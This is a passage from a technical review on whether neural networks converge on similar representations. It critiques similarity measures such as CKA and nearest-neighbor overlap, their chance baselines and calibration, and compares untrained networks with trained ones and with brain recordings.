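No single baseline matches ordinary SAEs on all the measures, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match them is too strong. In tests across three layers in two language models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the differences in probing are small given how much of each baseline is random. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance. The same problem arises when researchers search another network for each unit's best match.

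The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional representation typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. The frozen decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active, and descriptions depend on that activity. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter test of descriptions, and only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7.

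Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions don't match the true features.

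Some measures can tell a trained SAE from a random one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one on CLIP, a model that links images and captions. An existing score called MS was nearly the same for both, and a score based on nearest neighbors was higher for the untrained SAE. The paper's own scores, which match latents to concepts that people have labeled in the images, were much lower for the untrained SAE. As in the board games, the measures that worked compared latents with a list of features fixed in advance, so being easy to describe was not enough to raise a latent's score.

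## What similarity score do unrelated representations get?

Many convergence studies compare whole layers rather than individual units or latents, using a single similarity score. Two common scores are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) overlap. Unrelated representations average above zero on both, and their CKA can be close to 1.

### Two scores and a small example

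Both scores compare the representations that two networks give to the same n inputs. For linear CKA, let X be a table of network A's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for network B. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances, apart from a constant factor, between every unit in A and every unit in B. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out that this sum also compares the networks' kernels, so CKA is the cosine similarity between two centered kernels. Rotating a layer's representations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

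For mutual k-NN overlap, let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A. Then

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose networks A and B each have one unit and process the same four photographs. A's activations are 0, 1, 4 and 5, and B's are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Both sets average 2.5. If we subtract this mean from each activation, the products of the paired values sum to 14, and the squares sum to 17 for A and 13 for B. CKA is therefore 14² / (17 × 13) = 0.89. With k = 1, the first and last photographs have the same nearest neighbor in both networks but the middle two don't, so the overlap is 0.5.

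Shuffling B's four values can pair its activation for one photograph with A's activation for another. Averaged over all possible orders, CKA and the overlap are both 1/3. With so few inputs, unrelated representations get a third of the maximum score by chance.

### Width raises CKA but not neighbor overlap

If B's neighbors are unrelated to A's, the expected neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of units, because each of A's k neighbors has that probability of also being on B's list. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, as in Huh and colleagues' study, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

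The CKA score of two unrelated representations depends on the number of units and the number of inputs. If each representation has d independent units with equal variance, measured on n inputs, the squared correlation between two unrelated units averages 1/(n − 1), so the d² pairs contribute about d²/n to the numerator. In the denominator, each unit correlates perfectly with itself and slightly, by chance, with the others, which gives about d + d²/n. The ratio is d/(n + d), or roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n.

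| Units in each representation | Expected CKA, 1,024 inputs | Expected 10-NN overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.0098 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

Width also inflates the score when the representations are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for pairs that share part of their signal. If a pair's CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, its measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

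The calculation in the table assumes that all units vary independently, which real units don't. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles:

expected CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1).

Here PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It is 20 if the activations vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along others, however many units the layer has. Two such layers with 4,096 units each would have a baseline of 20/1,023, or 0.02, instead of the 0.80 that their width suggests. Width alone doesn't determine the inflation, so it has to be measured in a real comparison.

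Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can score unrelated representations well above zero because it includes the diagonal of each kernel, which holds each input's inner product with itself. In a very wide random representation, different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal entries are large and the rest are small. Any two such kernels are similar, whatever the inputs are. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centering to match. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero when the inputs to one representation are shuffled relative to the other.

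*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested debiased CKA by comparing brain scans of three people who had looked at photographs of objects with two image classifiers' activations for 720 of the photographs. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for shuffled scans. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correct pairing in early visual areas. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise or shuffling the pairing raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

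*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to neighbor overlap. It subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by 1 minus the chance level, so 0 means chance and 1 means identical neighbors.

### Searching many layer pairs raises the score again

Researchers usually don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers followed a bell curve and varied independently, the best of 1,024 would be more than three standard deviations above the average.

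Searching for the best-matching layers raises the expected 10-NN overlap on 1,024 inputs only from 0.0098 to about 0.013, because the standard deviation is about 0.001 if the inputs' overlaps vary independently. The problem is larger for CKA because its baseline differs between layers, and the search tends to select layers with high baselines. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance, although similarity between neighboring layers reduces the effective number of comparisons. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so raw CKA can rise with model size because of both depth and width, even without convergence.

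### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled data. They first compute the observed score, including any search over layers. Next they shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order in all its layers, and repeat the search. After a few hundred shuffles, they pool the observed score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the score at the 95th percentile as the threshold. With 199 shuffles, this is the 190th of 200 scores. The calibrated score is

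(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A perfect score stays at 1.

Suppose two wide models have a best CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.33. Two narrower models with a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10 get (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.44. The wide pair has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated one.

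Gröger and colleagues applied this to Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
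| Mutual k-NN overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above their shuffled versions on both kinds of measure. Calibration weakened the evidence that better language models have an overall geometry more similar to that of vision models, but not the evidence that the models are related. A version of CKA that considers only very close inputs was near 1 before calibration and near 0 after. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

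The drop from 0.86 to 0.45 may depend on the calibration method. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest shuffled baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If this baseline grows faster with model size than the real score, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between best-layer CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration preserved the direction of the CKA trend in all four model families they tested. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend, so these results don't settle whether there is overall convergence.

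The studies also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration cut the correlation between debiased CKA and capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 within each family. The smaller change is easier to explain because, according to Shi and colleagues' formula, shuffled debiased scores for 1,024 inputs typically differ from zero by only about 0.0014, which leaves little for calibration to subtract.

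Neighbor overlap is sensitive to how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations before scaling each representation to length 1. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers in the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between neighbor overlap and model size was 0.84 with the cap and −0.92 without it.

### The size of the evaluation set changes the question

For a fixed k, nearest-neighbor overlap depends on how many inputs are available as neighbors. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the overlap was 0.135 when neighbors came from 1,024 captioned pictures and 0.008 when they came from 15 million.

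Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, in which case it is the nearest neighbor in both models. Among millions, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Both are sensible neighbors, but they are different items, so the overlap between the models' neighbors falls.

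The chance level falls much faster than the measured overlap as the number of inputs grows. An overlap of 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 inputs, while 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. Identical representations would share all their neighbors at any number of inputs. The models share fewer than one in a hundred in the larger set, but a permutation test would still give overwhelming evidence of a relation.

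Two models of the same kind, such as two language models or two vision models, kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, so overlap doesn't always collapse as the set grows. Between vision and language models, the overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues raised k to 1 percent of the set, roughly the proportion in the original study (10 out of 1,024). They conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They raise the same objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis, because its "local" neighborhoods also covered about 1 percent of the inputs.

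Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the larger evaluation set, because a fixed k covers a smaller neighborhood in a larger set. When they increased the set from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between language models trained from different seeds hardly changed. These results support Koepke and colleagues' description of what the models share, but they also mean that two overlap scores are comparable only if k is a similar fraction of the evaluation set.

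### Shuffled pairs and untrained networks test different things

The permutation null tests whether two representations are related at all. Shuffling removes the effects of shared inputs, shared architecture and learning together, so a score above the shuffled ones could come from any of them. The untrained baseline tests whether the relation is learned.

Untrained networks can pass the permutation test easily. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how vision models represent words and estimates chance scores by shuffling words of equal length. Every real score was higher than all of its shuffled scores, even when one of the two models was untrained. Two untrained models can also score well above chance. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models shared 59 percent of their neighbors on average.

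One of Gröger and colleagues' simulations seems to contradict this. They fed the same Gaussian noise to pairs of unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of zero. This is surprising because wide random layers roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, so giving both networks the same inputs should raise their score. Noise also lacks the groups of similar inputs found in photographs or sentences, so the simulation doesn't give us reason to expect calibration to remove the agreement between untrained networks on real data. The retest with 204 pairs used shuffled pairs as its reference, so it can't separate learned agreement from agreement that untrained networks would also show.

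The untrained baseline, which compares two untrained networks, also differs from a comparison between a trained network and an untrained one. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased CKA of 0.010 to 0.058 between trained image classifiers and untrained networks of the same design. Such low scores mean that training changed the representations a great deal, but two untrained networks could still be very similar to each other.

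Researchers can also try to subtract the effect of shared inputs directly. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, model each network's kernel K as

K = αK₀ + remainder,

where K₀ is the kernel of the raw inputs and α is the value that makes the remainder as small as possible. They then compute CKA on the two remainders. For 20 small photographs, the first layers of two randomized networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it with further training on similar images. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72. The randomized networks weren't strictly untrained, since Cui and colleagues made them by adding large random noise to trained weights.

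Another experiment tested whether networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 were more similar than pairs of randomized networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified at most 28 percent of the trained pairs as more similar, while the corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block on, the corrected version identified at most 4 percent. The correction removes only similarity that is proportional to similarity between the raw pixels. If the architecture makes two inputs more alike in both networks for some other reason, the score still includes that agreement.

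## How similar are untrained networks to one another?

Untrained networks with similar designs often represent many of the same inputs as similar, and in one study this overlap was greater among untrained language models than among trained ones. The overlap varies widely between studies because it depends on the inputs, the layers and how researchers read the activations.

### Early measurements

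In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) designed a measure to detect shared features even when no single units match. They counted a unit as matched if a weighted sum of matched units in the other network reproduced its activations to within a chosen error. Their algorithm starts with all the units in one layer of each network, removes those that fail this test, and repeats the test on the rest until no unit fails. The similarity of the two layers is the share of units that remain.

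This similarity was very low in most convolutional layers of trained networks, and almost zero in deep networks. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues reported some similarity between two untrained networks, and much less between an untrained network and a trained one. They suggested that the untrained networks were similar because their weights came from the same distribution. This is plausible, because a weighted sum of many random units can often approximate another unit from the same distribution, even if no single unit comes close.

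A year later, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing networks. They used it to compare two untrained 18-layer convolutional networks with different seeds, and untrained networks with trained ones. In their main experiment, networks trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers, but were much less similar to untrained networks. They concluded that the shared representations require training.

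Training moves some layers further from their starting point than others. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, note that the first layers of trained and untrained networks in the earlier study had a CKA slightly above 0.8. They trained an 18-layer network with residual connections for 4,000 passes through its data, using Adam, a common optimization method. Late in training, the first layer's CKA with its own random starting state was close to 1, and the layer also resembled random first layers from other seeds. Probes trained on this layer changed their decisions more than the CKA would suggest, so the layer had still learned something about the task. But two trained networks may have similar first layers partly because both layers still resemble random ones.

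### Untrained language models that agree more than trained ones

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 problems, 200 from each of four collections covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They did the same with randomly initialized models and averaged the similarity scores over all 91 pairs of models.

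The mean CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbor overlap, whose chance level doesn't depend on layer width, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 versus 0.435).

The untrained models agreed more than they would have if they had only separated the problems by collection. If each problem's five neighbors were picked at random from the other 199 problems in its collection, two models would share on average 5/199 of them, or about 0.025. The paper gives the number of neighbors as 5 in one place and 10 in another, but even with 10 the expected overlap would be only about 0.05.

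Usama and Chang conclude that much of the reported convergence comes from architecture and that learning makes models less similar, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. The scores alone don't establish this, because the untrained models also shared their inputs, and the difference of −0.252 doesn't separate what the models learned from what training overwrote.

### Which layers the averages cover

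Elsewhere in the paper, trained models have much higher scores than 0.612.

| Comparison between trained models | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Set against the untrained models | 0.612 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Embedding layer | 0.000 |
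| Middle layers | 0.944 |
| Deep layers | 0.917 |

The "decision" is the layer where a probe can first predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly.

Usama and Chang don't state which layers their averages of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained models cover. If they cover the whole network, which they may, the trained average would fit a network with 56 percent of its layers before the decision, since 0.56 × 0.875 + 0.44 × 0.274 is about 0.61. In that case, the later layers, where each model prepares its output, would lower the trained average. In the earlier layers, trained models would be about as similar as untrained models are on average. However, the score of 0.917 for deep layers doesn't fit this explanation, because most deep layers would presumably come after the decision.

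The scores for hard and easy problems are also difficult to compare with the overall averages because they come from 201 and 224 problems instead of 800, and fewer inputs tend to raise both ordinary CKA and neighbor overlap. On both measures, the untrained models' score lies between the trained models' scores for easy and hard problems. For neighbor overlap, the untrained score is 0.592 and the trained scores are 0.584 and 0.645. To find out whether training made the models less alike, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained scores layer by layer on the same problems.

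### What the last token contains

The CKA of 0.000 in the embedding layer suggests that the prompts all end with the same token. This layer only looks up a stored vector for each token, so every prompt would then have the same final vector. Usama and Chang attribute the score to the models' different vocabularies, but even unrelated representations should score slightly higher. The participation ratio in Shi and colleagues' formula is never below 1, so on 800 inputs the expected CKA of shuffled representations is at least 1/799, or about 0.001.

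More likely, every prompt ends with the same token, such as a colon or a marker that opens the model's reply. The last token's vector would then be identical for all 800 problems. Subtracting the average would leave only zeros, and CKA would be zero divided by zero, which a program can record as 0. The paper doesn't describe how the prompts end, so this is an inference.

If it is correct, all differences between problems at the last token come from attention to earlier tokens. An untrained transformer that attends almost equally to every token adds roughly an average of the prompt's word vectors, so prompts with many words in common would have similar representations in both models. The score of 0.864 might therefore reflect the wording of the 800 prompts as much as it reflects transformers. Researchers could check this by giving each word a random vector, averaging the vectors over each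 prompt, and computing the CKA between two such sets of averages.

The rise from 0.000 in the embedding layer to 0.944 in the middle layers also isn't good evidence of learning. Usama and Chang take it as a sign that convergence emerges through learned transformations, but their untrained models reach 0.864.

### Changing the seed and changing the design

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) provide more detailed data on untrained networks in *To Align or Not To Align*. They made three random versions of each of 20 vision models and 17 language models as part of their work on COMPASS, a method for predicting whether two pretrained models will work well together.

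The comparison used neighbor overlap with k = 10 on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, it used the layers with the highest overlap after calibration against shuffled pairs.

| Networks compared | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Random versions of the same model (vision) or family (language) | 0.72 to 0.89, mean 0.83 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Random versions from different families | about 0.54 | about 0.35 |
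| Pretrained and random versions | 0.09 to 0.28, mean 0.19 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

In vision, changing the seed leaves most of the neighbors unchanged, as the kernel argument predicts for wide networks. Changing the design makes more difference, but networks from different families still share about half their neighbors. However, the six vision families are quite similar before training. All of them use vision transformers, and they are named mainly after training methods, which have no effect on the random versions. They differ in details such as the size of the patches into which a network divides a picture. We therefore can't infer from the average of 0.54 how many neighbors an untrained transformer would share with an untrained convolutional network.

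Untrained language models are less similar to one another than untrained vision models are. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of language-model designs. The comparison may also be uneven, because the vision figures are for versions of the same model, while the language figures are for model families, one of which includes both the original LLaMA models and Llama 3.

The paper's descriptions of these data don't always match the numbers. The captions describe the overlap between pretrained and random networks as near zero, but it averages 0.19 for vision models, far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance even without calibration. For language models, the overlap ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, so some pretrained models share about as many neighbors with random versions as untrained models from different families share with each other on average. The paper also gives the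 number of language families as nine in one appendix and seven in another.

Still, training clearly moved the vision models far from their random versions. Even the best-matching layers of a pretrained and a random vision model overlapped by only about 0.19 on average.

The untrained language models in Gröger and colleagues' study also agreed less than those in Usama and Chang's, where the average overlap was 0.592. Gröger and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens of a caption, while Usama and Chang used activations from the last token of problems from four collections. Researchers therefore can't apply an untrained baseline from one study to another.

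*The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image encoders from backdoors, reports that alignment was 30 to 100 times higher in trained models than in their randomly initialized counterparts, and attributes the difference to learning rather than architecture. On a score that can't exceed 1, a 30-fold difference means that the untrained score is at most about 0.03. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.54 between untrained vision transformers, unless the two studies used very different models, layers or scores.

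### Does early similarity predict later similarity?

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether families that are similar before training are still similar afterward. The overlap between two families' random versions correlated with the overlap between their pretrained versions, with r = 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision families and r = 0.91 across 42 pairs of language families.

Overlap between networks before training can correlate strongly with their overlap after training, even if training moves every network far from its starting point. Suppose untrained networks with designs A and B have an overlap of 0.7, and each has an overlap of 0.5 with a network of design C. After training, A and B have an overlap of 0.4, and each has an overlap of 0.3 with C. All three pairs have become less alike, and each network may now have little in common with its own starting state. Yet the correlation between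 early and later overlap is 1, because A and B are still the most alike pair and the other two pairs are still tied.

The correlation can't come from shared starting weights, because the random versions used newly drawn weights, not the ones the pretrained models started from. It must come from the design or something that goes with it. For example, two networks that divide pictures into large patches may both blur fine detail, both before and after training.

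Shared training may also contribute to the correlation. One of the vision families is CLIP, and another consists of CLIP models trained further to classify photographs. Random versions of the two should be very similar because they have the same architecture. The pretrained versions should also be similar because the second family started from the first one's trained weights. This pair would strengthen the correlation even if architecture had no lasting effect.

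Pairs within a family raise the same problem. Six families form only 15 pairs of different families, so a total of 21 implies that the analysis also paired each family with itself. Networks in these six pairs have similar designs before training and share a training method. Suppose initial overlap has one value for all same-family pairs and a lower one for all the others. The correlation would reach 0.69 if the final overlap of same-family pairs were about 2.1 standard deviations higher on average. Initial overlap would then not predict which different families end up alike. The 42 language pairs are harder to interpret, because seven families would give 28 pairs counted this way and nine would give 45.

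Pairs that share a family are not independent data points either. Each vision family appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual family can shift six points. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻⁴ for vision and 10⁻¹⁷ for language, which greatly overstate the certainty if they were calculated as though every pair were independent. A better test would shuffle the family names in the table of final overlaps and recompute the correlation after each shuffle. Six families can be arranged in only 720 ways, so the smallest possible p-value for vision would be 1/720, or about 0.0014.

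Gröger and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why early overlap should matter. It assumes that the expected gap between two networks, essentially 1 minus their overlap, is at most the initial gap times a factor that shrinks toward zero during training. Pairs that start closer together then have a stronger guarantee of ending up close. But in Usama and Chang's averages, the gap grew from 0.408 to 0.565 during training, so the theorem would give no useful guarantee for those models. Early overlap could still predict which models end up most alike, as in the example with designs A, B and C, but for some reason other than a shrinking gap.

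## Do untrained networks predict brain activity?

Researchers also compare networks with brains. If a network trained on photographs represents them the way a person's visual cortex does, two systems with very different hardware and histories have ended up with similar representations, which would be the widest form of universality. But some of the match can come from the photographs themselves, as it can between two networks. Untrained networks predict some brain activity, especially in the areas that process an image first. Trained networks usually do better in areas involved in recognizing objects.

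### RSA and fitted regression

Most of these studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in each voxel as a sign of nerve activity. A brain region's response to a photograph is a list of values, one per voxel. No voxel corresponds to a particular unit in a network, so researchers have to compare brains and networks indirectly.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares dissimilarities. For photographs i and j,

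Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where aᵢ is the list of responses to photograph i and r is the correlation between the two lists. Researchers compute this table once for the brain region and once for a network layer. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, usually a rank correlation.

Fitted regression instead predicts the response of each voxel v from the layer's activations:

ŷᵥ = bᵥ + Σₖ wᵥₖ xₖ.

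Here xₖ is the activation of unit k, and each voxel v has its own fitted constant bᵥ and weights wᵥₖ. Ridge regression, a common way to fit them, keeps the weights small by penalizing their squares. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to photographs left out of the fit. This is a linear probe with brain activity as its target, so a layer with more units has an advantage too.

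The two methods can rank networks differently. If 10 of a layer's 1,000 units behave like the brain region, regression can rely on those 10, while in RSA the other 990 dominate the dissimilarities. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* describes combining the two by first fitting weights to a network's components and layers, then comparing dissimilarity tables on independent data.

### Results for the visual cortex

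In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) recorded brain activity in 15 people who looked at 118 photographs of objects. They used RSA to compare this activity with an eight-layer network trained to recognize 683 kinds of object and with an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network matched V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, better than the trained one did. It did worse in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognizing objects, and in part of the parietal cortex.

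They also measured the brain's magnetic fields, which track activity by the millisecond. The untrained network matched this activity too, but significantly worse than the trained one from about 166 milliseconds after a photograph appeared. In the trained network, deeper layers tended to match later activity, with a correlation of 0.35 between a layer's number and the time of its best match, while in the untrained network the order was reversed (−0.6). This is better evidence of learning than how well each network matched the activity, because the architecture alone doesn't produce the order seen in the brain.

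Cichy and colleagues also trained one network on photographs with randomly assigned labels and another on images of noise. Both matched V1 less well than the network trained on real objects, and therefore less well than the untrained network. Training can evidently lower the match with V1 even when there is nothing useful to learn. Saxe and colleagues found that random convolutional units can respond selectively to oriented edges, as many V1 cells do. An earlier version of the Cichy paper, *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, suggests that this is why untrained networks match V1 well.

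This doesn't extend to every early area. V2, the next area after V1, contains cells that respond to natural textures. In *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2*, under all three fitting methods, a convolutional network fitted recordings from these cells less well with random weights than with trained weights.

Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, reported a more surprising result, because it concerned inferior temporal cortex (IT). They used representational similarity analysis, with 92 images and 15 adults, to compare the standard AlexNet with a variant that normalizes its activations differently and begins with fixed edge filters. With random weights, the variant matched IT better than the trained standard AlexNet did in four of seven layers. Training improved the standard network's match to IT in every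 layer but the first. It worsened the variant's match in four layers, whether or not the training used labels.

The random variant and the trained AlexNet differ in both architecture and training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The comparison is also statistically weak, because only the first layer's advantage would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for testing seven layers. The variant's decline after training is better supported. With the correction, three of the four drops would remain significant for training without labels, and two for training with labels. The edge filters also complicate the comparison, because they were designed by a person rather than set at random. Truzzi and Cusack reply that in earlier work an edge detector alone matched IT much less well than AlexNet did.

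In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner asked which network designs best predict brain activity without training. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers, greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer, and fitted regressions to brain data. The best untrained convolutional networks came close to a trained AlexNet in people's early visual cortex and reached about 70 percent of its score in higher visual areas. In monkeys, some rivaled AlexNet even in inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

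The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the other two designs still scored much lower with just as many. Removing the ReLUs sharply reduced the convolutional networks' scores, as did scrambling the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a connected patch. The networks that predicted brain activity well were still poor at classifying scenes, so a good match with the brain doesn't require features that are useful for recognition.

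*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) describes random-weight networks that matched brain data better than trained classifiers did, under both regression and RSA. But an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for this match, so the designs carried information about the brain even though the weights were untrained. These networks show what an architecture can achieve, but they can't serve as an untrained baseline for a network whose designers never used brain data.

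### Untrained language models

Studies of language had reported similar results. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) used regression to compare 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. Some untrained transformers predicted the recordings well, which suggested that the transformer design itself has something in common with the brain's language system.

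Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found simpler explanations, one of which is how researchers split the data. In a widely used fMRI dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. If researchers assign sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, neighboring sentences often end up in different sets. Brain responses recorded close together in time are similar whatever the sentences mean, so a model can score well by detecting which sentences were neighbors. With such splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

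When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighboring sentences together, the untrained models explained nothing on this dataset beyond the effects of a sentence's length and its position in the passage. An untrained transformer can easily encode both because it adds a vector for each token's position. A high score for an untrained language model is therefore weak evidence that its architecture processes language as the brain does.

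### A reported advantage at V1 and its reversal

Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, raised a similar problem for vision in a series of papers from 2026, though the later papers overturned much of what the earlier ones reported. In the first, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger trained small convolutional networks on 8,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The brain data came from the THINGS fMRI dataset and covered three people viewing 720 photographs of objects. The RSA score at V1 was 0.053 for untrained networks and 0.022 for networks trained with backpropagation.

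Both scores are small, but noise in the data limits how high any model can score. Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, from how well different people's data agree. Here one person's table correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.051, so the untrained networks seemed to capture about as much as the data could show.

In May, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* reported that a single pass through the training images reduced the V1 score by 25 to 90 percent, and that two learning rules modeled on the brain preserved more of the score than ordinary training did. A correction in August withdrew the second claim because a software fault had made the networks trained with those two rules normalize each batch of test images by the batch's own statistics. With the fault fixed, one of the rules, predictive coding, reduced the score more (by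 0.040) than ordinary training did (by 0.031).

A third paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that the untrained advantage depended on the size of the test images. It was 0.030 at 224 pixels but −0.001 at 32 pixels, the size used in training. As a baseline with no network, Leutenegger described each photograph by a single number, its average luminance. This scored 0.054 at V1, as high as the untrained networks, so reaching the noise ceiling meant very little.

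The fourth paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), changed the conclusion. It added ridge regression and a second fMRI dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), with eight people and 515 photographs. Regression favored the trained networks in both datasets, at every level of spatial detail tested. The RSA results depended on how Leutenegger processed the responses. Of 28 distinct RSA analyses of the THINGS data, 5 clearly favored the untrained networks, 9 clearly favored the trained ones, and 14 were inconclusive. No RSA analysis of NSD with its standard processing clearly favored the untrained networks.

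The decisive step was whether the analysis removed the response that all the photographs had in common. Some voxels respond strongly to almost any photograph and others weakly, which gives the region a shared response profile. Suppose the response to photograph i is gᵢp + sᵢ, where p is the shared profile, gᵢ is how strongly the photograph evokes it, and sᵢ is specific to the photograph. If p and the specific parts are all uncorrelated and equally large, the correlation between two responses is

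gᵢgⱼ / √[(1 + gᵢ²)(1 + gⱼ²)].

Two photographs with g = 2 have a correlation of 4/5, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. Two with g = 0.5 have a dissimilarity of 0.8, and a mixed pair has 0.6. Because the photographs' specific responses are unrelated in every case, the table mostly reflects how strongly each photograph drives the region.

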